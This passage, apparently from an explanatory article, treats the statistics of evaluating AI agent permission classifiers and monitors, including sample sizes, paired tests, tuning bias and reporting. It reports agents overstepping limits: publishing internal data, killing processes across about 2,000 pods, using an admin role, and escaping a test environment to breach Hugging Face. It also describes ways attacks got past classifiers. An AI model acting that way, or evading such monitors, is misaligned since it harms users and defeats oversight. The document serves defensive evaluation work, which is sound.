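Testing each version on its own set of risky actions is expensive. To detect a rise in recall from 83% to 90% with 80% power (an 80% chance of getting p below 0.05), a team would need about 370 risky actions for each version, or 740 in all. If both versions judge the same actions, the number depends on how often they disagree:

| Design | Fixes | Breaks | Risky actions needed |
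|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sets | – | – | 740 |
| Same set, unrelated mistakes | 15.3% | 8.3% | 376 |
| Same set, similar mistakes | 9% | 2% | 174 |
| Same set, no breaks | 7% | 0% | 110 |

These figures use a normal approximation, and the exact test needs somewhat more. Testing both versions on the same set halves the collecting and labelling, even when their mistakes are unrelated, because each action is used twice. The rest of the saving comes from the two versions tending to make mistakes on the same actions. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance, and in one of his examples it amounts to a third. In the 43-against-47 example, pairing narrows the margin of error only from 13 points to 12, because B missed only 2 of the 9 actions that A missed.

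If B really raises recall from 83% to 90%, with fixes on 9% of actions and breaks on 2%, the exact test on 52 actions has only about a 16% chance of giving a p-value below 0.05. A team that drops every change without a significant result will therefore discard most real improvements of this size.

Repeated runs help more when comparing classifiers than when estimating recall. Pairing removes much of the uncertainty from the choice of actions, so inconsistency between runs makes up a larger share of what remains. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared pairs of language models on many tests and found that this inconsistency typically mattered more than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, two typical models that each score around 50% need to differ by 11 points for a statistically significant unpaired result. Pairing lowers this to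 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. A classifier that answers "block" or "allow" may vary less from run to run than models that write whole programs, and so gain less from averaging.

A team can check whether some of the disagreements between versions A and B could be noise by running A twice and counting how often the two runs disagree. If they differ on 6.4% of actions, the rate for one language-model judge in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, they will disagree on about 3 of the 52 actions, so some of the 10 disagreements between A and B could be noise too. Once the team averages several runs, each action has a fractional score and McNemar's test no longer applies. *evalci* offers a permutation test instead. It randomly flips the sign of each action's score difference between A and B, repeats this many times, and counts how often the average difference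 is at least as large as the observed one.

All these tests assume that the actions are independent. Five errors fixed in one session may reflect a single improvement, so grouped actions need the same correction as before, applied to the differences between the two classifiers' results.

### Auto mode against 1,053 people

Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers is also a paired comparison, because the testers and auto mode judged the same dangerous commands. The testers take the place of version A. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour, and nothing dangerous ran if they approved a command.

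Testers refused 13.6% of the commands and auto mode blocked 89%. If auto mode is treated as the new version, Anthropic's counts give 800 fixes (commands only auto mode stopped) and 6 breaks (commands only the testers stopped). A split this uneven would essentially never happen if the two were equally good. The difference in recall is 75 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 73 to 78 if all 1,053 results are independent.

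The paired counts also show that a person would add little as a second check. Together, the testers and auto mode stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than auto mode alone, because testers refused just 5% of the commands that auto mode allowed.

The independence assumption is doubtful because the number of different commands is unknown. If the vendor drew on a pool of 20 commands, the classifier was tested on only 20 distinct problems, and its 89% would have an interval of roughly 69% to 97% instead of 87% to 91%. Even 69% is far above the testers' 13.6%, so the conclusion that auto mode caught more than these testers is still well supported, though the exact size of the difference is much less certain.

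Auto mode's block rate stayed flat over a session, while the testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% to about 5%. Each tester received only one dangerous command, so the decline is a difference between testers who received it early and testers who received it late. If careful testers worked slowly and saw fewer prompts, fewer of them would have received it late, which would account for part of the decline. Fatigue is still a plausible explanation, and auto mode's flat rate suggests that the later commands weren't harder to recognise.

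The study's setting is artificial, and Anthropic has a stake in the result. The study also covers only dangerous commands, so a program that blocked everything would have stopped all 1,053. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or auto mode refused harmless commands.

Anthropic compared flagged sessions from real work and found less serious unrequested harm in auto mode than under manual approval, but the comparison wasn't paired. People who approve actions by hand may give their agents different jobs than auto mode users do, and the published results don't show how much of the gap this explains.

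### What the second stage costs

For some changes, the team knows the direction of the effect before testing. Auto mode's second stage can cancel blocks but not add them, so on risky actions it can produce breaks but no fixes. The 52 cases can only be used to measure how many breaks it produces.

Anthropic's miss rate on those cases rose from 6.6% (three or four misses) with the first stage alone to 17% (nine misses) with both stages, so the second stage released five or six risky actions that the first had caught. The 95% interval for the loss of recall is 4 to 21 percentage points if it released five, and 5 to 23 if it released six. McNemar's test is no use here because the design already guarantees that recall can't rise. Its p-value is also 0.06 for five released actions and 0.03 for six, so whether the loss counts as "significant" depends on how one reads a rounded percentage.

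The second stage released about 95% of the harmless actions that reached it but only 10% to 12% of the risky ones. In a stream where one action in 1,000 is risky, it prevents between 350 and 1,900 wrong blocks for each additional risky action it lets through. Most teams would probably accept that trade, though a team whose agents can reach a production database might not.

The guarantee depends on how the stages are connected, so it doesn't apply to prompt changes. Adding a rule about force-pushes to a language model's instructions should make it block more force-pushes, but the longer prompt may also change its verdicts on deletions. The team has to test for both fixes and breaks because a prompt change can produce both.

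### Choosing a version on the test set

So far, B has been a single version that the team picked in advance. But a team usually tries many prompts and keeps the one with the best score, and that score is too high even if each measurement was fair.

Imagine 20 prompts that all have a true recall of 83%. On 52 cases, each score has a standard error of about 5 points, so some prompts will score 78% and others 88%. The best of the 20 will catch about 48 of the 52 on average, or 92%. The team would announce a gain of nine points that consists entirely of luck. More prompts make this worse, and more test cases reduce it:

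| Prompts tried | 52 risky actions | 217 risky actions | 1,000 risky actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +6 points | +3 points | +1 point |
| 20 | +9 points | +5 points | +2 points |
| 100 | +12 points | +6 points | +3 points |

These figures assume that the prompts make unrelated mistakes. Prompts for the same model tend to miss the same actions, so the real inflation is usually smaller. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, the inflation falls from nine points to about six, which is still as large as many of the improvements a team might hope for.

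Apollo Research's *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026) shows how small the real differences between prompts can be. Apollo started with a prompt of about 281 lines for rating the severity of an agent's misbehaviour from 1 to 10, and removed eight of its components one at a time. It scored each version on 1,094 sessions with three models. Only one removal, that of the instruction to write out the reasoning step by step, had an effect larger than the noise on how well the models ranked the sessions. By a stricter measure, the average error in the rating, three of the eight removals made a clear difference. The reference ratings came from other models, so the errors are approximate. If 1,094 sessions are too few to separate most of these prompts, a team that tests similar changes on 52 cases will mostly be choosing between them by chance.

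Anthropic seems to have tuned and tested its classifier on the same 52 cases, and it doesn't say how many versions it scored. If it scored only a handful, the 17% may be just a few points too low. The 6.6% is more suspect, because Anthropic adjusted the first stage specifically to catch more of these actions.

The standard remedy is to tune on one set and measure on another that nobody has looked at. With only 52 cases, setting aside half leaves 26 for the final test, and the margin of error for recall grows from 10 points to 14. It is often easier to freeze the classifier and then test it on the risky actions that turn up over the following months. Those cases can't have influenced the prompt, and Anthropic says it is expanding its set anyway. But once the team uses the new cases to choose the next version, those cases become tuning data too.

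### Apollo Research's held-out attacks

Another way to keep a test set unseen is to have someone else hold it. Anthropic did this with Apollo Research, whose synthetic attacks covered broad failures, data exfiltration and safety-related threats. Apollo first gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, along with recommendations.

Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public or contains uncommitted work. Apollo then tested the new version on a held-out set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Over the shared and held-out sets together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

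The fixes and breaks are a better result to cite than the drop from 12% to 7%, because they come only from the held-out set. The drop also includes the shared attacks, which Anthropic had studied. Anthropic could have corrected the classifier's errors on those one by one without making it better at recognising new attacks.

It also helps that Anthropic published both fixes and breaks, because an unchanged classifier that gives inconsistent verdicts will catch some of its earlier misses on a second run. On average, it will also miss an equal number of attacks it caught before. If the classifier originally missed 12% of the held-out attacks, then per 1,000 attacks it fixed about 60 misses and introduced about 18 new ones. That difference is too large for inconsistency alone to explain.

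Whether the real counts were that convincing depends on the number of attacks, which Anthropic doesn't give:

| Held-out attacks | Fixes | Breaks | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 2 | 0.29 |
| 300 | 18 | 5 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 18 | below 0.001 |

A few hundred attacks would be enough, if they were reasonably independent.

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) confirms that Anthropic implemented Apollo's recommendations but gives no figures. Apollo plans to run such red-teaming campaigns periodically with AI developers, for example when a new version of a monitor ships. Each round would need new attacks, because the developer learns something from every result it receives, even if the result is only a percentage.

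### Checking for wrong blocks after every change

A classifier can catch more risky actions by blocking more of everything, so a gain in recall means little until the team has also compared the versions on harmless actions. A team looking only at misses would have shipped the variant of Anthropic's classifier that received only tool calls, even though it blocked actions that users had plainly requested. In the Apollo exercise, information about whether a repository is public could reduce wrong blocks as well as misses, but neither company has published the false-positive rate before and after the change.

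Comparing two versions takes little labeling, because people need to read only the actions on which the versions disagree. Suppose a team runs versions A and B on the same 10,000 logged actions. B blocks 30 that A allows, and A blocks 15 that B allows. Reading those 45 actions at 30 seconds each takes less than half an hour. The versions agree on the other 9,955, so labeling them wouldn't change the difference in wrong blocks or in risky actions caught. If all 45 are harmless, B makes 15 more wrong blocks than A, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.04. If 2 of the actions that only B blocks are risky and the rest of the 45 are harmless, B catches 2 more risky actions than A but makes 13 more wrong blocks.

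If the team also reads the actions that both versions block, it can compare their recall without knowing how many risky actions both missed. Recall is the number of risky actions blocked divided by the number of risky actions in the stream, and the second number is the same for both versions, so it cancels:

recall of B / recall of A = risky actions B blocks / risky actions A blocks

If A blocks 8 risky actions and B blocks 10 on the same traffic, B's measured recall is 1.25 times A's, whether the traffic contains 20 risky actions (50% against 40%) or 10 (100% against 80%). The ratio is very uncertain with counts this small, but the team can add more traffic without searching the allowed actions for misses.

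Logged actions can't show how sessions would have gone under a new version, B, because the agent in the log was responding to the old version, A. If A blocked a command that B might have allowed, the log doesn't contain what the agent would have done after running it. To compare the outcomes of whole sessions, a team has to assign new sessions to A or B at random. The two versions then no longer judge the same actions, so the comparison needs a much larger sample.

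Measurements from live use can also show a rise in wrong blocks that the logged actions didn't predict. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI tracks how often Auto-review rejects requests, how often users override it, how much delay it adds, and which commands it flags most. If rejections and overrides both jump on the day of a release, the new version is probably blocking more harmless actions. A slow rise over several weeks is harder to interpret, because users may have started giving the agent riskier work.

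## Deciding whether the evidence is enough, and reporting it

It is easier for a team to decide honestly whether to rely on a classifier if, before testing it, they write down the recall they need and the false-positive rate they can tolerate. Once people know the result, they tend to justify a threshold that the classifier already meets, such as deciding that 80% is enough after seeing a score of 83%.

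### Setting the requirement before the test

The team should compare its requirement with the worse end of the confidence interval, which is the lower end for recall and the upper end for the false-positive rate. Auto mode's recall on Anthropic's 52 overeager actions was 83%, with an interval of 70% to 91%. That result would narrowly meet a requirement of 70% and clearly fail one of 95%. If the requirement were 80%, the test would be inconclusive, and the team would need more cases. Comparing the requirement with the measured recall would be too lenient, because a classifier whose true recall is just below the requirement would pass almost half the time.

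For a set of known size, the rule comes down to a maximum number of misses. These are the limits for 52 risky actions at one-sided 95% confidence:

| Recall to show | Most misses allowed | Chance that a classifier with 83% recall passes |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 19 | over 99% |
| Above 70% | 9 | 61% |
| Above 80% | 5 | 10% |
| Above 90% | 1 | under 0.1% |
| Above 95% | No result is good enough | 0% |

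A team that needs 80% can therefore work out in advance that 52 cases are too few.

The tolerable false-positive rate depends on what happens after a wrong block. When a person is present, a wrong block usually leads to just one retry. When Claude Code runs without a user interface, it has nobody to ask, so Anthropic has it end the process after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, an unattended job would reach twenty wrong blocks after about 5,000 harmless actions on average, or about 3,700 at the upper end of the interval. Three in a row may happen much sooner, because an agent often retries something similar after a block.

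The limit on false alarms should also apply to whole actions. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested 24 models that check each tool call against many separate rules. One model, Jev 1.14, wrongly fired on 2.49% of the rule checks that should have been negative. But each action went through 23 blocking rules, and at least one of them fired on 77 of 252 harmless actions (30.6%). A team that had only set a limit of 3% per rule would have accepted this version. After Beno added examples and counterexamples to the rules, the false alarm rate fell to 0.83% of rule checks and 4.8% of harmless actions.

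### Turning rates into counts

A requirement is easier to judge when it is expressed as a number of incidents. Suppose the classifier reviews a million actions, of which 1 in 1,000 is risky. With a miss rate of 9% to 30%, it allows roughly 90 to 300 risky actions. It also wrongly blocks about 4,000 harmless ones. For a company with 100 developers whose agents each send 200 actions a day for review, a million actions is 50 working days, so about two to six risky actions would get through every day. If only 1 in 10,000 actions is risky, there would be 9 to 30 misses over the same 50 days, but still about 4,000 wrong blocks.

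Whether 300 misses are too many depends on how severe they are and whether anyone can undo them. Most teams can tolerate an overwritten scratch file every day, but not a deleted customer database once a year. A rough way to judge is to compare the time saved by avoiding wrong blocks with the time needed to repair the extra misses. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, the second stage of auto mode's classifier prevents between 350 and 1,900 wrong blocks for each additional risky action it lets through. If a wrong block takes ten seconds to deal with, that saves about one to five hours. By this measure, the second stage is worth using if the average risky action it releases takes less time than that to repair. Restoring a branch from a colleague's copy might take ten minutes, but replacing a leaked password and checking who used it could take days.

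An average of the harm from errors hides rare disasters, so irreversible actions need their own recall requirement. A small test set can't show that a classifier meets a strict one. If a classifier caught all 10 irreversible cases in a test set, its miss rate on such actions could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Showing a recall above 99% at the same confidence would take 299 cases without a miss.

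Few teams will collect that many, and they can do more by making the harm impossible or reversible. An agent without production credentials can't delete the production database, and with a tested backup the team can repair a deletion in a few hours. Anthropic's hard denies probably help too, but less. They instruct the classifier to ignore the user's consent, the part it usually got wrong, but it still has to recognise the action as data exfiltration.

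### What the 52 cases support

People will make broader claims from Anthropic's result than "43 of 52". Here is how some of them hold up:

| Claim | Do the 52 cases support it? |
|---|---|
| Auto mode blocks most overeager actions of this kind | Yes |
| It blocks at least 90% of them | No |
| It is safer than careful human review | They don't address this |
| It will block 83% of risky actions at another company | They don't address this |

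The evidence strongly supports the word "most." If the true recall were 50%, the chance of nine or fewer misses would be about one in a million. Even if Anthropic had tuned the classifier on these cases and this had hidden ten more misses, 19 misses would still be few enough to show a recall above 50%. The claim does need the qualifier "of this kind," because the cases are all actions that someone at Anthropic noticed.

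The 52 cases don't show a recall of 90%, but they don't quite rule it out, because a classifier with exactly that recall would miss nine or more of them about 7% of the time.

Nobody has published how a careful reviewer would do on the same actions. The set would also favour the human reviewer in such a comparison, since some cases were included because an employee denied them. The 1,053 paid testers who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands show how ordinary reviewers behave partway through a long session, not how a careful reviewer would do.

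### Deploying on imperfect evidence

In its March article, Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate an improvement for people who had switched off permission checks. It says auto mode is meant for them and for tasks where careful approval isn't worth the effort, and is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". Since August, however, auto mode has been the default on most plans, so it now also reaches people who used to read every prompt. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes production changes themselves.

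The case for deploying anyway is strong when the alternative is no check. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point either bypassed them or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. For these users, a recall at either end of the interval, 70% or 91%, is better than zero, so collecting more cases couldn't change the decision.

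The classifier may still prevent less harm than its recall implies. Wu and colleagues found that agents caused harm in 19.7% of SABER tasks with no approval system and 14.8% with auto mode, a reduction of about a quarter. On their own tasks, where the danger is inside a tool that the command runs, harm fell only from 71.6% to 62.7%. These comparisons are rough because auto mode ran with a substitute classifier model, each task ran once, and the agent without approvals ran in different software. Even so, much of the harm seems to have been in places where the classifier couldn't detect it.

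A weak measurement can also do damage if it persuades a team to remove other safeguards. Suppose restricted credentials make 800 of an agent's 1,000 risky actions impossible, and the other 200 go through. If the team adds a classifier with auto mode's recall, about 35 go through (19 to 59, using the ends of the interval). But if the team relies on the classifier and gives the agent full credentials, about 170 go through, and possibly as many as 300, which is more than the 200 that went through before the team had a classifier.

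Restrictions are a nuisance, so teams are tempted to drop them when a published recall figure seems to justify it, but how often they do so is an open question. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted on his weblog that auto mode beats constant approval prompts, but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the commands in the tester study and asked for more independent confirmation. He thinks no version of auto mode could stop an attack in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to fetch some model files before running the tests, using a second package that secretly steals data. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) similarly describes several layers of protection, so that safety doesn't depend on any single one. Trębacz and colleagues also warn against treating Auto-review as a guarantee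 of security.

### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic has one result that covers harm in real work rather than verdicts on test cases. It found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of flagged manually approved sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions. The sessions date from May and June 2026 and came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

Both percentages have flagged sessions as their denominator, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. Imagine 100,000 sessions in each mode, with 63 seriously harmful ones in each. If the pipeline flags 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally safe. In general,

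rate of flagged harm per session = share of sessions flagged × share of flagged sessions with harm

The advantage therefore disappears if the pipeline flags auto mode sessions about 2.6 times as often. That would be a large difference, but Anthropic doesn't publish the flagging rates. Auto mode sessions may well be longer, because the agent doesn't stop for approvals. A longer session has more chances to be flagged, but the agent also has more chances to do harm in it, so comparing harm per action might favour auto mode more.

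A language model graded the sessions, and Anthropic reports no check of its grades against human ones. Errors that are equally common in both modes wouldn't explain the gap. If the model wrongly marked 1% of harmless sessions in each mode, the true figures would be about 5.4% and 1.4%, and the ratio between them would be larger than the published one. Unequal errors are more worrying, because wrongly marking 4% of the harmless manual sessions and none of the auto mode ones would be enough to produce the gap.

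One possible cause is the definition of unrequested harm. In manual mode, a user may have read a risky command, understood it and approved it, yet the action could still count as unrequested because the user hadn't explicitly asked for it.

Users could still choose whether to use auto mode in May and June, so the two groups may have differed in experience as well as in the work they gave their agents. Anthropic could have avoided most of this problem by switching a random half of accounts to auto mode first, then comparing all sessions from both halves, flagged or not.

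Readers can't calculate an interval either, because Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions. With 1,000 flagged sessions in each mode, the difference of 3.9 points would have an interval of about 2 to 6 points. With 200 in each, the interval would just include zero. Anthropic found a difference in the same direction at every severity level, so the result is reasonable evidence that auto mode users weren't suffering more serious harm than people who clicked through prompts, but poor evidence that switching modes would cut anyone's risk by more than half.

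### A reporting checklist

Readers need certain facts to judge a recall figure, and most of them fit on one page. The table lists these facts and what the three companies published about their classifiers in the articles that introduced them:

| What to report | Anthropic (auto mode) | Trębacz and colleagues (OpenAI) | Gomes and McPeak (Cursor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 Thinking, low reasoning | A small model, unnamed |
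| Labelling policy | Block rules summarised | Categories of harm listed | General principles |
| Share of actions reviewed | Not given, but exemptions listed | 7.2% in an illustrative flow | "Only a small share" |
| Risky cases | 52 real, 1,000 synthetic | Synthetic, number not given | Synthetic, number not given |
| Harmless cases | 10,000 real calls | Requests that users approved, number not given | 6,122 labelled rows from real sessions, risky share not given |
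| Agreement between labellers | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Risky cases held out from tuning | Apparently not for the 52 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Recall | 83% real, 94.3% synthetic | 90.3% overeager, 99.3% on three kinds of prompt injection | Not given |
| False-positive rate | 0.4% | 0.9%, if every approval was right | Not given |
| Confidence intervals | None | None | None |
| Precision | Not given | Not given | Not given |
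| Repeated runs | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, to find unstable verdicts |
| Typical misses | Described with examples | Described briefly | Not described |

Anthropic's article reports its results best, mainly because it gives the sizes of its sets, which let readers calculate their own intervals. OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases behind its 90.3%. It could be as few as 31, with an interval of 75% to 97%, or 1,000, with an interval of 88% to 92%. OpenAI is more open about its policy than the table suggests, because the full text is in the public Codex repository, as OpenAI's documentation notes. Claude Code users can also print its default rules with a command.

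Anyone reporting recall should define its denominator in a separate sentence. Anthropic has a separate system in which Claude rates its own conversations for harm. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, this system flags 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flags. The denominator here is the conversations the more expensive classifier flagged, not all harmful conversations. If that classifier made no false flags but found only 80% of harmful conversations, the cheaper system's recall over all harmful conversations could be anywhere from 62% to 82%.

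Details of the set-up can matter just as much. *Ajar* (2026), a benchmark of defences for agents, had to get an agent to propose each test action. Auto mode allowed some actions and denied others when the testers put the instruction in the system prompt, but it allowed every action when they put the same instruction in the user's message, presumably because the classifier treats the user's words as authorisation. The agent never proposed some of the actions, so auto mode's score covers fewer cases than the scores of the other defences.

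Beno's evaluation shows that a small company can report most of this. Beno fixed the blocking threshold in advance, sealed the held-out cases before running any model, and calculated intervals by resampling whole families of related cases. The dataset is public. Beno also acknowledges that the cases are synthetic, that language models wrote and labelled them, and that he reused the held-out set after seeing results. His company is building a product on these models, which is another reason for others to repeat the test.

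A fair report of Anthropic's figure might read: "In March 2026, auto mode running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 blocked 43 of 52 overeager actions that employees had denied or later flagged in real sessions (83%, 95% interval 70% to 91%). We used the same cases to tune the classifier, and the figure doesn't cover actions that nobody noticed." The counts and the statement about tuning are inferences from what Anthropic published, so only Anthropic could confirm them.

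### Enlarging the set after release

Once the classifier is in use, the team can collect the risky actions it lacked before. A basic procedure has four steps:

1. Save every incident and near miss, with the classifier's exact input, its verdict, the policy version and how the case came to light.
2. Label a random sample of allowed actions every week, and record each action's chance of selection.
3. Keep the new cases away from whoever tunes the classifier until the next test.
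4. Retest when the agent, the classifier or the policy changes, and on a fixed schedule even if nothing seems to have changed.

Recording how each case was found guards against selecting cases that make the classifier look good. Anthropic's August article describes three dangerous actions that auto mode blocked inside the company. One agent tried to publish an internal report on a public code-sharing site after an upload failed. Another tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs software. The third needed to set up read-only billing access but tried to use a role with full administrative control. Adding these to the 52 cases would raise recall from 82.7% to 83.6%, but only because Anthropic was writing about successes.

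OpenAI samples unflagged activity in its newer internal monitoring, which looks for agents that misbehave but doesn't approve individual commands. A lightweight first layer screens the activity, and a random 5% of what it passes still goes to a model-based reviewer, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. OpenAI does this because it is still finding out whether the first layer can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report. Because the sample is 5%, each problem the reviewer finds represents about 20 that the first layer missed. If the reviewer found three, the estimate would be 60 missed problems, with an interval of roughly 12 to 175. The reviewer will also miss some problems, so people should label part of the sample.

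Random sampling finds a permission classifier's misses slowly. If 1 in 1,000 actions is risky, Anthropic's published rates imply that about 1 in 5,900 allowed actions is a miss, so labelling 200 a week would find about two misses a year. Among the actions that the first stage flags and the second clears, about 1 in 780 is a miss, so taking 150 of the weekly labels from that group would find about 10 a year. The other 50 should still come from actions that neither stage flagged, or the team will never find the misses among them.

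Recorded incidents also make good regression tests, which check that an old failure hasn't come back. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later replayed their recorded behaviour with its new monitors running. Diario TI reports that the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face's systems. This suggests the monitors would catch a repeat of the incident, but it is a single case that OpenAI had studied closely, and no independent group has published a check of the replay.

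Scheduled retests are necessary because a hosted model can change without a new name. Beno sent identical requests to two hosted models two weeks apart, and their recall moved by 2.5 to 3.8 points. Random variation between runs could account for some of that. A team that runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every month also has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The first bad result should therefore lead to a second run, unless the newly missed actions include an irreversible one.

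When a new agent replaces the old one, the team has to collect new cases to measure the classifier's recall on the new agent's mistakes. The saved cases contain what the old agent attempted, and the new agent may make different mistakes. Rerunning the classifier on the saved cases still shows whether it has become worse at them.
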